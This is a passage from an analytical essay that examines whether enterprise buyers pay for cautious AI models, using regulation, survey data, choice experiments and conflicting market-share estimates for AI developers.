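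These changes can make a careful model more attractive, since a company that bears its own losses gains more by avoiding them. But the exclusions don't directly reward choosing a careful model, because they cover cautious and permissive models alike. They define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. If insurers charged less for models with low error rates, buyers would have a discount to weigh against the drawbacks of caution.

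American Banker cited a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few generative AI products existed in 2021, so even a small number of lawsuits by 2025 would have produced a large percentage increase. Gallagher Re also sells its services to insurers. The figure is better evidence that insurers face a new kind of claim than that an average company faces a large loss.

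### What the rules require in late 2026

A mistake can get a regulated company in trouble with its regulator as well as a customer. So far, though, few rules written specifically for AI bind the companies that buy it.

In April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on how banks should test and monitor models. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), announced that the new guidance set no enforceable standards and that regulators would not criticise a bank for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because the regulators consider them new and quickly changing.

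Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that by June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were nevertheless asking banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches (ways to stop a system at once) in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

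The OCC followed in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The title is the OCC's term for AI, taken from a recent executive order.) The framework's main principle, which is close to the answering rule, is that the more harm a failure could do, the stronger the bank's controls could be. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Where the consequences are serious, a bank might have a person approve each action before it takes effect. Elsewhere, a person might monitor the system and step in when necessary.

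Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) noted that this framework has no enforceable standards either. Banks' existing legal duties still apply, even when a model's mistake causes a bank to break lending law. The examiners' questions give banks a reason to choose a system they can explain and control, which might be a cautious model or a permissive one with strict limits on what it can do.

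The OCC's example also suggests that L depends more on the task than on the industry. A bank can lose almost nothing when a model makes a mistake in an internal draft, while an unregulated video game company that lets an agent issue refunds may have more to lose.

The main US law on health data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which mostly concerns privacy and security. A hospital that lets a developer handle identifiable patient records generally needs a contract that limits how the developer may use them and requires it to protect them. This makes a leak expensive, which is one reason regulated customers may object when a developer stores their prompts. The cost of a wrong diagnosis comes under malpractice law instead. So a hospital can have a large L for both leaks and wrong diagnoses, and a model that is good at preventing one may be no better at preventing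 the other.

The European Union has gone further, but its main requirements are not yet in force. Its AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The obligations for these uses, which include human oversight and adequate accuracy, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

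A European bank that signs a three-year contract today will be using the model when the high-risk obligations begin, so it has reason to ask now for records, testing and human control. But those rules can't explain much of what European companies have already bought, except where buyers prepared early.

### Checks that buyers add themselves

Even a company with a large L might prefer a permissive model and add the caution itself. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to do this. They had a model answer each question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system gave no answer. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers from all four models tested, which came from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

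A buyer could build this filter without the developer's help, but would have to call the model three times instead of once. The filter is useful only if it separates likely errors from likely right answers. If the bank sent 80 of the bold model's 1,000 answers to staff at random, it would avoid only one or two of the 20 errors, and its loss would grow from $5,100 to about $5,500. The careful model does better because it sends staff the queries on which mistakes are most likely.

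Allowing a model to decline may not be enough to stop it from guessing. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with instructions that allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. Individual models classified from 0.5% to 92% of the invented species as if they were real. The lowest rate came from gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, so a buyer may not need a large or expensive model to get this kind of restraint.

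Staff can also check the answers. Suppose the bank's employees check everything the bold model writes, catch every error and treat each one as an ordinary handover. The bold model is then worth $4,700 per 1,000 queries before the cost of checking. If each check costs $2, the bank keeps $2,700, more than twice what it gets from the careful model without checks. With the careful model and the same checks, it would keep only $1,885. The unchecked careful model is worth more than the checked bold one only if a check costs more than about $3.40. This seriously weakens the claim that costly errors lead businesses to buy careful models, because the companies that fear errors most are also likely to check the most. In practice, however, staff miss errors, and checks slow down work the bank wanted to automate.

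Buyers can also add caution more easily than they can remove it. A bank can put a filter on a permissive model, but it may have no way to get an answer from a model that refuses a harmless question. Companies with good engineers therefore have reason to want a model that lets them set the threshold for answering. The tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed would encourage developers to build such models, because each question states the penalty for a wrong answer and the model has to decline more often when the penalty is higher. The bookshop and the bank could then buy the same model and give it different instructions.

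A small clinic that buys workplace seats may have nobody to build a filter or measure whether one works, and its doctors may be too busy to check every answer. It therefore has more reason than a better-staffed buyer to pay for caution that the developer has built in, if it can find out which models have it.

### When the person choosing does not pay

The answering rule treats a company as if one person made the choice and bore all the consequences, but in a large organisation these are often different people. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case in which lawyers used three AI tools to write an outline for a brief. Colleagues at two firms copied material from the outline into the brief, and nobody checked it before filing. The corrected version still contained six errors that the tools had produced. The court struck out the briefs, refused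 the request for evidence that the briefs had been filed to support, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. The lawyers who used the tools saved some time, but the firms had to pay and their client lost a ruling.

Suppose the employee who chooses the bank's model bears only a tenth of the loss from an error, perhaps because most errors come to light after the employee has moved to another job. A wrong answer then costs the employee $50 instead of $500, and the threshold for answering falls from 97% to 73%. The bold model looks better to the employee, worth $3,900 per 1,000 queries against $3,525 for the careful one. With these numbers, anyone who bears less than 15% of the loss will make the wrong choice for the bank.

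By contrast, a compliance officer may get the blame for a model's errors but no credit for its right answers, and may not have to pay for the staff who handle the cases it doesn't answer. Such an officer would gain by sending every case to staff. The lawyer whom the Alabama court called incompetent may also have lost far more than the firm did. Businesses with the same L can therefore buy very different models, depending on whether engineers or compliance officers choose.

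Companies can reduce the problem by making the person who benefits from a system also answer for its failures. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. Owners who have to explain an error to the board will probably give more weight to its cost, even if the error doesn't affect their pay.

### Harm that falls on other people

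L includes only the buyer's own losses. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $25 and costs people outside it $475, with v and c as in the bank example. The company's threshold for answering is 50%, and it would choose the bold model. If it had to bear the full $500, its threshold would be 97% and it would choose the careful model. The company would switch to the careful model once law or reputation made it bear a little over a tenth of the outsiders' loss.

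In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake. Otherwise, the passenger would have borne the loss. Courts do much the same when they make lawyers pay the other side's fees for dealing with cases invented by AI.

The law can also give a company a reason to care about deliberate misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban covers using such systems as well as selling them. A European company that offers its customers an image generator therefore has its own reason to want safeguards against these images, even though the people protected may never be its customers.

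Buyers suffer little of the harm from many other kinds of misuse, so they have little reason to pay for safeguards against it. If a criminal asks for help with a cyberattack and the model gives correct instructions, there is no wrong answer to count under the rule. The victims may never learn which model the criminal used, let alone connect the attack to a particular business that pays for that model.

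## What business buyers say they want

The second premise of the argument is that businesses want careful models because errors cost them so much. Surveys can test this by asking buyers what they want (stated preference), though not by showing what they actually buy (revealed preference). In recent surveys, business buyers have put accuracy and security at or near the top of their lists, often above price. This supports the premise less than it seems to, because the surveys rarely separate caution from other things and don't make buyers give anything up to get caution.

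### A narrow lead for "security and safety"

The result that best supports the premise that business buyers reward cautious and predictable AI models is in *2024* (2024), an annual report on generative AI in business by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Between 24 September and 8 October 2024, Menlo surveyed 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with at least 50 employees. It reported that companies moving to a new model most often cited security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). These shares add up to 173%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that companies switch models for safety.

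The lead of security and safety over expanded capabilities is too small to mean much. For a share p of a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.46 and n = 600, that is 4 percentage points, so the true figure for security and safety could easily be anywhere from 42% to 50%. The figure for expanded capabilities could be anywhere from 37% to 45%.

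The margin of error on the gap between two reasons is larger, about 5.6 points if citing one reason doesn't affect the chance of citing the other. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four reasons is only 5 points. The margin would be smaller if the same people tended to cite both reasons. It would be larger if only companies that had switched models answered the question, for example about 8 points with 300 answers.

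The order also depends on how Menlo grouped the answers. Performance and expanded capabilities were separate options, though both are reasons to want a better model. Between 42% and 83% of respondents cited at least one of them, or about 66% if the two answers were unrelated, so a single option for "a better model" would probably have come first. Security and safety shared an option, although a company can care about one and not the other.

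Many respondents probably had data protection in mind. Earlier in 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asked companies why they liked openly available models. Control ranked above cost, and a16z (2024) explained control partly as the security of proprietary data. Menlo's respondents blamed data privacy for 21% of failed pilot projects and technical problems, especially hallucinations, for 15%. A bank that cites "security and safety" because it wants its prompts deleted counts as a buyer that values safety, even though it might reject a developer that stores prompts to catch misuse.

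Another Menlo question shows how much wording matters. When Menlo asked how companies chose AI applications (finished products built on models), only 1% mentioned price, compared with 44% when it asked about changing models. The most common answer was return on investment, at 30%. Return on investment takes price into account, so people worried about cost may have given that answer instead.

### Performance takes over in 2025

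Nine months later, Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that companies switch models for performance rather than price. Between 30 June and 10 July, it had surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications, which were either enterprises with at least 5,000 employees or start-ups that had raised at least $5 million. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had changed developers.

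Menlo relied partly on what these companies had done. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. Companies could have saved money by staying with older models as their prices fell, but they generally moved to the best one.

This is good evidence that price mattered little to these buyers, but poor evidence about whether they value caution. A company that replaces one Claude model with another keeps the same developer and much the same safety policies, so its choice doesn't show how much it values them. Only the 11% that changed developers, 16 or 17 of the 150 companies, had to weigh one developer's policies against another's.

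Menlo surveyed IT decision-makers across US business the first time and people who build AI products the second time, so the result doesn't show that buyers changed their minds after 2024 either. Builders can often add their own checks, so the model developer's caution matters less to them.

### Accuracy, data and the law in 2026

The largest of the recent surveys comes from Morning Consult, a polling company, which has less at stake than an investor in an AI developer. *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted on 21–24 July 2026, of 3,003 US managers with a say in business decisions. Of these, 500 worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees and another 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999. The rest came from businesses of all sizes.

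Respondents rated how important 12 factors were in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. At the largest companies, 78% called the accuracy and quality of outputs very important, 75% said the same of keeping data private and secure, and 73% of meeting legal and compliance requirements. Cost came eighth at these companies, at 52%, and last at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, at 45%. The margin of error for each group is 4 points, so the top three factors at the largest companies are close together but clearly ahead of cost.

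Companies' reasons for past changes followed a similar pattern. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the previous year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason and 48% gave security, privacy or data governance. Only 22% gave lower cost.

This is strong evidence that big companies want accurate answers, secure data and legal compliance, all of which mainly protect the buyer. But a company can want all three without wanting a cautious model, since a capable but permissive model may be accurate and come with an excellent data contract. Compliance is the closest of the three to caution, though a company may also be able to comply by putting strict limits on a permissive model.

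Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 survey covered 100 executives at vice-president level or above from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) disclosed in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that the firm invests in OpenAI and that the sample was not random. They described the executives' reasons without ranking them. Executives consistently credited rapid gains in capability for Anthropic's lead in software development and data analysis. When an established supplier offered a product, 65% preferred it, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler procurement. This kind of trust is a reason to buy from a familiar company such as Microsoft, whichever model it uses.

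In August 2026, the news site VentureBeat asked companies what concerned them most about letting a developer coordinate their agents. The 169 qualifying respondents worked at organisations with at least 100 employees and had chosen to take part, and mid-sized companies outside the technology industry were overrepresented. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 28% named inflexibility across models and tools, and another 16% named lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier. A company that wants to combine models and change them freely may also prefer to set its own limits on what those models can do.

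When buyers ask for predictability, they sometimes mean predictable pricing. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), which covered 306 senior IT and AI executives in 38 countries, found that they prioritised security and integration and favoured predictable pricing. A model with a predictable price can still give different answers to the same request.

### Why the answers may mislead

Respondents can only choose from the answers on offer. Futurum Group's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports that 876 decision-makers' top criterion for choosing AI suppliers was expertise and experience with AI, at 52%. Expertise was not among the main reasons in Menlo's 2024 report. A company that wanted a model to admit uncertainty might choose accuracy in one survey, safety in another and expertise in a third.

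Survey respondents also give up nothing by calling security a priority. An IT manager who cares mostly about price may still put security first, because responsible IT managers are supposed to. Rating scales make this easier, because respondents don't have to choose between factors. Morning Consult's respondents could have called all 12 factors very important, and nobody asked how much accuracy they would give up for better data protection, or how much they would pay for either.

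The people who answer surveys may not be the ones who choose the model. Menlo's next annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), drew on a November survey of 495 US decision-makers. It estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications comes through products that individual users adopt first, nearly four times the share for traditional software. It also described programmers as fairly insensitive to price and willing to pay more for performance. An executive can sincerely tell a pollster that compliance comes first while the company's programmers adopt whichever tool writes the best code.

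### Minimum requirements and qualities buyers pay for

Buyers who say they want caution can mean two things, even if they are sincere and well informed. They may require a minimum level of caution before they consider a model, but not reward the developer for exceeding it. Or they may be willing to pay more the more cautious a model is.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. It first screens out any model that makes more than 20 serious errors per 1,000 summaries. It then ranks the remaining models by how much staff time they save and buys the best one. All the models cost the same. (The figures are invented.)

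| Model | Serious errors per 1,000 summaries | Staff hours saved per week | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 95 | Fails the screening |
| B | 18 | 90 | Wins the contract |
| C | 10 | 84 | Ranks second |
| D | 2 | 80 | Ranks third |

The hospital could truthfully tell a pollster that safety was very important, since it rejected the most useful model for safety reasons. But D, which makes a ninth as many serious errors as B, ranks last among the models that passed. If A's developer could reduce its errors from 30 to 20 without losing more than four of the 95 hours, A would win the contract, but reducing them further would bring no extra reward.

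Let e be a model's errors per 1,000 summaries and h the hours it saves. This hospital picks the model with the highest h among those with e no higher than 20. A hospital that weighed safety against time saved would pick the model with the highest h − ke, where k is the number of saved hours it would give up to avoid one error per 1,000 summaries. If k is 1, the four models score 65, 72, 74 and 78, and the hospital buys D.

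The surveys would be consistent if large companies used security to draw up a shortlist, then chose the best-performing model on it. These companies could honestly call security very important, but it would decide fewer purchases as more developers met the requirement. Some sign of this appears in Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey, in which about 80% of companies were comfortable using models hosted directly by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024.

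Minimum requirements still reward some safety work. A developer that fails a bank's screening earns nothing from that bank, so the work needed to pass can be very profitable. Because buyers set different minimums, each improvement may get a developer onto a few more shortlists. Across the whole market, this can look much like buyers paying steadily more for greater safety. The reward stops once the developer meets the strictest buyers' requirements, unless those buyers raise them.

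### Experiments that put a price on reliability

In a choice experiment, researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in several features, usually including price. The choices show how large a price increase people would accept for a better feature. They don't spend real money, but each choice makes them give up one thing to get another.

Berger and von Garrel (2023), in *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry*, ran a choice experiment with 162 decision-makers in German manufacturing. The product was an assistant for employees, for tasks such as booking meetings and looking up stock levels. Each participant saw ten sets of three offers, chose one from each set and said whether they would buy it. The features that varied included how reliable the assistant was, how well it explained itself and how far the supplier had adapted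 it to the company.

Participants got the most value from 99% reliability, even after allowing for its price. Going from 94–95% reliability to 99% always added €50 per 1,000 requests, so the experiment could not show the most they would have paid, but it implies that the average participant valued the improvement at €50 or more. The improvement means 40 to 50 fewer failures per 1,000 requests, so avoiding one failure was worth at least about €1. The assistant mostly did routine office work, and a bank explaining loan terms might pay far more to avoid a failure. Reliability here meant how often the assistant succeeded, so these buyers were paying for ability, not for a willingness to decline requests.

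von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, set separate prices of €3, €6 and €9 per scan. Between September 2020 and March 2021, 114 German radiologists each made ten choices between two tools and buying neither. The researchers estimated how much each feature added to a tool's appeal and how much each extra euro took away. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of the feature in euros. By this method, a tool that found abnormalities the radiologist would miss was worth about €3 more per scan than one that only matched the radiologist. Speeding up diagnosis by 50% instead of 10% was worth about €5.

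These radiologists would pay for better quality but would pay more to save time. Von Wedel and Hagist thought this might reflect how Germany pays for health care, since outpatient practices earn more by treating more patients and get little extra for treating them better. Radiologists responsible for a budget were more put off by high prices than the others, which is further evidence that answers depend on who is asked.

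The researchers had planned to include tools that performed worse than a radiologist, but dropped them after experts in a trial avoided every such tool, whatever else it offered. Radiologists therefore seem to require a tool to perform at least as well as they do, and to be willing to pay for better performance than that.

Participants in other health care experiments also tended to put performance first. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30, while privacy was the least important in eight. Most of the studies were of patients or the public, so they are only indirect evidence about enterprise buyers. Privacy mattered much less than in the business surveys, perhaps partly because participants had to give up something else to get it.

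One of the reviewed experiments tested preferences closer to caution. Lewandowska and colleagues asked 82 radiation oncology professionals in Australia about AI systems for planning treatment, and measured the value of each feature in time instead of money. The professionals valued keeping accuracy at its current level, instead of letting it fall, at 111 minutes. They valued human control much less, putting a system that assisted staff instead of acting alone at 32 minutes.

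A much larger experiment may give better evidence on companies. *Determinants of AI Adoption among Workers and Firms* (Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer, 2025), a plan registered in October, describes giving 4,000 German firms five choices each between two AI applications. The applications differ in whether a person supervises actively or only watches, and in their main advantage, such as enhanced safety or lower cost. But the plan describes total costs only as low, medium or high, so the experiment can't show how many euros a firm would pay for safety. "Enhanced safety" could also mean fewer accidents on a factory floor rather than a more cautious AI model.

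### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments measured what businesses would pay for a model that declines more often, or for safeguards that protect other people. To find out, researchers could ask people who choose models for banks, hospitals and software companies to pick between models that are equally capable but differ in four ways:

- W, the number of wrong answers per 1,000 requests
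- R, the number of harmless requests refused per 1,000
- S, which is 1 if the model has safeguards against misuse that protect outsiders, and 0 if it doesn't
- P, the price in dollars per 1,000 requests

The researchers would vary all four independently and use the choices to estimate a, b, c and d in

appeal = −aW − bR + cS − dP.

The average buyer would then pay a/d dollars to avoid one wrong answer and b/d dollars to avoid one needless refusal. If a were 0.04, b 0.01 and d 0.02, those amounts would be $2 and 50 cents, so the buyer would accept up to four needless refusals to avoid one wrong answer. If c were −0.1, the buyer would also want a discount of $5 per 1,000 requests before accepting the safeguards that protect other people.

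The formula treats every wrong answer as equally bad. The researchers could detect a minimum requirement by testing four error rates, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50 per 1,000, and estimating the appeal of each separately. If buyers hardly distinguished 1 error from 20 but nearly always rejected 50, caution would be a minimum requirement rather than a quality they pay steadily more for as errors fall.

The experiment need not be very large. Von Wedel and Hagist used a rule of thumb that multiplies 500 by the largest number of levels any feature has, then divides by the number of choices each participant makes times the number of products in each choice. With four error rates and ten choices between two models, this gives 500 × 4 / (10 × 2) = 100 participants. Each group being compared, such as compliance officers and engineers at banks, would need about that many.

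*Purchasing Managers' Willingness to Pay for Attributes that Constitute Sustainability* (Goebel, Reuter and colleagues, 2018) examined what professional buyers would pay for sustainability, a feature that mostly benefits other people. Researchers running a similar study of AI buyers could make the choices real by selling each company a month's access to one of the models it picked, at the stated price. A developer could also offer randomly selected customers different prices for a stricter and a looser version of the same model, and learn from their bills what the extra caution was worth to them.

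## What businesses spend, and how far the figures can be trusted

The third premise of the argument is that businesses spend money on the careful models they say they want. Nobody publishes figures for how much businesses spend on caution, so people who make the claim usually point to Anthropic's growing share of the enterprise market. But sources disagree about the size of that share, and different 2026 sources rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft as the market leader.

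### Menlo's estimates of market share

The figures that put Anthropic furthest ahead come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The web page for the firm's latest annual report, *2026* (2026), has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | What Menlo said it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | Spending on models |
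| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | Use of models, not spending |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Spending, estimated from API use |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | API spending |

Menlo put Anthropic's share at 24% in 2024, so by these estimates it has more than quadrupled since 2023.

The series mixes two measures. Menlo Ventures said in July 2025 that its shares measured use rather than spending, but its December report, by Tully and colleagues, described them as shares of estimated dollar spending. Yet both reports gave OpenAI the same 50% for 2023. For each report, Menlo asked companies what share of their AI work ran on each model and gave heavier users more weight. For the December report, it also compared the results with developers' published finances.

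Shares of use and spending can differ a lot because models have different prices. In September 2026, open models, which anyone can download and run, handled 19% of the tokens that US enterprises used but received only 4% of the spending. They cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. At those prices, for every 100 million tokens, the 19 million from open models cost about $2.50 and the other 81 million about $57, which is consistent with the 4% share.

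Price differences could also explain why Anthropic's share was 32% in July 2025 and 40% in December. If its models still did 32% of the work but cost 42% more than its rivals' on average, they would account for 40% of spending. But prices can't plausibly explain the whole rise from 12% to 55%, because Anthropic would have to charge about nine times as much as its rivals.

Menlo's estimates also depend on few companies. The surveys behind the last three rows of the table had 150, 495 and nearly 400 respondents. An estimate of spending should give heavier users more weight, but a handful of them can then determine the result. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that in the latest survey, the average company had spent about 2.5 times what it planned on AI and the median company about 1.2 times. A few very heavy users therefore pulled up the average.

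Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has data on how concentrated the spending is. Its economist Kharazian (2026) wrote in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If spending were equally concentrated among Menlo's 400 respondents, four companies would account for 80% of it, and the estimated shares would be about as precise as those from a survey of six companies that all spent the same amount. Checking the results against developers' finances would catch a large error, but probably not one of a few percentage points.

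### Why Menlo has two totals for 2025

Menlo Ventures estimated the whole market in 2025 at $37 billion in one report and $33 billion in the next, because it changed what it counted. The $37 billion included $19 billion for applications, $12.5 billion for model APIs, $4 billion for training and adapting models, and $1.5 billion for other infrastructure. In 2026, Menlo counted only what companies spend on deploying AI, which excludes the $4 billion.

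Menlo has cut its 2024 total twice, from $13.8 billion to $11.5 billion after removing the cost of running models on rented computers, and then to $8.5 billion, presumably after removing training as well. Spending grew 3.2 times in 2025 under the older definition and 3.9 times under the newer one. The figure for 2023 is $1.7 billion under both.

The total for 2026, $176.8 billion, is an annual rate as of September, not the amount spent during the year. When spending rises quickly, the annual rate is much higher than the amount spent. A company whose monthly bill climbed steadily from $1 million in January to $5 million in September would have an annual rate of $60 million but would have spent only $27 million so far. It's also unclear which countries the totals cover. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) described the $37 billion as US spending, while 岳 described the series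 as global. Dubach found other estimates of the "AI market" in 2025 as high as $1.478 trillion. The estimates differ because each research firm included different things.

Under these definitions, Anthropic's 40% share covers only API spending, which made up $12.5 billion of the $33 billion in 2025. Its share was therefore about $5 billion, or 15% of what companies spent on deploying AI. Most of the rest went to applications, which include workplace seats for ChatGPT and Claude. Applications are now a much larger market. In 2026 companies were spending at an annual rate of $25 billion on chatbots and similar assistants and $34 billion on coding tools. The coding total includes $24 billion for coding agents sold by model developers.

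### What Ramp's payment records show

Each month, Ramp calculates each AI developer's adoption share, the percentage of businesses on Ramp's platform that paid that developer any amount by card or invoice. The figures are based on payments rather than survey answers. Ramp has no obvious interest in which developer leads, though its monthly index brings it publicity.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
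|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) showed OpenAI more than 20 percentage points ahead of Anthropic. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that nearly one in five businesses paid Anthropic by January, up from one in 25 a year earlier. Anthropic took the lead in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), and has kept it since.

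Anthropic's lead is more reliable than the percentages. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* gave changes from May to June that imply May shares of 41.0% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. Each company would have had to gain about seven points between April and May. That is hard to believe, since the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only about six points between April and October.

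Ramp probably changed its sample or its way of counting. VentureBeat (2026) reported that it covered more than 50,000 businesses in May, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) put the number at more than 85,000 by autumn. Some of Anthropic's apparent growth in the spring may therefore come from that change rather than real growth. However, the change would affect the figures for both developers, and Anthropic's lead grew from 2.1 points in April to 4.2 in October.

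Most of Anthropic's customers have not chosen it over OpenAI, because they pay both. In October 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers. A company that buys a few Claude seats for its programmers and ChatGPT for everyone else is counted as a customer of both. Its payments don't show whether it thinks either developer is more careful, or which it would keep if it could have only one.

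Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reports that when Anthropic took the lead, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that customers don't pay for its large corporate deals by credit card. This is only partly right, because Ramp also counts invoices. But Ramp has no data on large companies that pay their bills through another provider. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's data also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. These gaps can hide Anthropic's customers as well as OpenAI's, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

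### Surveys with other leaders

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found OpenAI well ahead in a survey of 100 very large companies published in January 2026. Wang and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of what these companies spent on models. Of the companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production (in working products or processes, rather than trials) and 44% used Anthropic's. The Decoder reported that the companies expected OpenAI to receive 53% of their spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

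Each investor's figures favour the company it has invested in, but both found that Anthropic was gaining. Wang and colleagues reported that, since May 2025, Anthropic had increased its presence in large companies more than any other leading developer. This finding is better evidence of Anthropic's growth than Menlo's estimate, because Andreessen Horowitz had a financial reason to play that growth down.

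The survey's adoption figures are also consistent with Ramp's, which showed Anthropic in the lead only later. At about the time of the survey, Ramp put OpenAI's adoption at 35.9% and Anthropic's at 19.5%. In both sources, OpenAI had about 1.8 times as many customers as Anthropic.

The spending estimates are harder to reconcile. Menlo estimated that OpenAI received 27% of API spending in late 2025, while Andreessen Horowitz put its share among large companies at 56%. If both are right, large companies supplied at most 48% of the spending that Menlo measured, even if everyone else spent nothing on OpenAI (0.48 × 56% is about 27%). This is possible, because Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding start-ups, which buy huge numbers of tokens, and its figure may include per-user subscriptions as well as API use. But Wang and colleagues also wrote that large enterprises hold most of the money in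 IT budgets. If that is true of API spending too, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

In its August survey, VentureBeat instead asked companies which platform they mainly use to build and coordinate agents. Of the 162 companies that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Marshall also reported that 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's.

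This result is some evidence against the claim that caution wins business. Unsupervised agents can do a lot of damage, so companies that valued Claude for its caution might be expected to build their agents on it. But the survey is weak evidence about who leads, because the lead moved from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June and back to Microsoft in July as the sample changed.

A month later, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 68% of enterprises used Google Cloud or Gemini in production, against 41% for OpenAI. A company running Claude on Google's cloud might count as a Google user here. In Morning Consult's July survey, more large companies had adopted Microsoft Copilot than any other product, but parts of Microsoft's office assistant run on Claude. In both cases, the company that sells the service may not be the one that made the model.

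### How one market can have three leaders

Even if every source were accurate and covered the whole market, they could still name different leaders. Take an invented market of 100 businesses and three developers, Ash, Beech and Cedar:

- Fifty small firms each pay Ash $100 a month for seats. Another 30 buy nothing.
- Eighteen large corporations each pay Beech $10,000 a month for seats and $2,000 for API use.
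- Two coding start-ups each pay Cedar $50,000 a month for API use.

| Developer | Adoption share | API spending | API spending share | Total spending | Total spending share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | $0 | 0% | $5,000 | 2% |
| Beech | 18% | $36,000 | 26% | $216,000 | 67% |
| Cedar | 2% | $100,000 | 74% | $100,000 | 31% |

Ash has the most customers, Cedar leads in API spending and Beech receives the most money overall. A survey that left out the coding start-ups, as Andreessen Horowitz's did, would miss Cedar entirely. A payments company like Ramp would miss Beech if the large corporations paid their bills through another provider.

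Suppose that Beech makes the most careful models and that the 18 corporations are banks. The banks would be spending as the third premise predicts, but neither the adoption share nor the API share would show it. If Cedar makes the most careful models instead, it can advertise a 74% share that depends on two start-ups, which may care only about code.

Spending on AI is in some ways more unequal than adoption. Adoption shares count each business once, however much it spends. In October the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200, about 600 times as much. The gap between adoption and spending may well widen, because companies now pay more for work done by agents and less for staff access, according to Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026).

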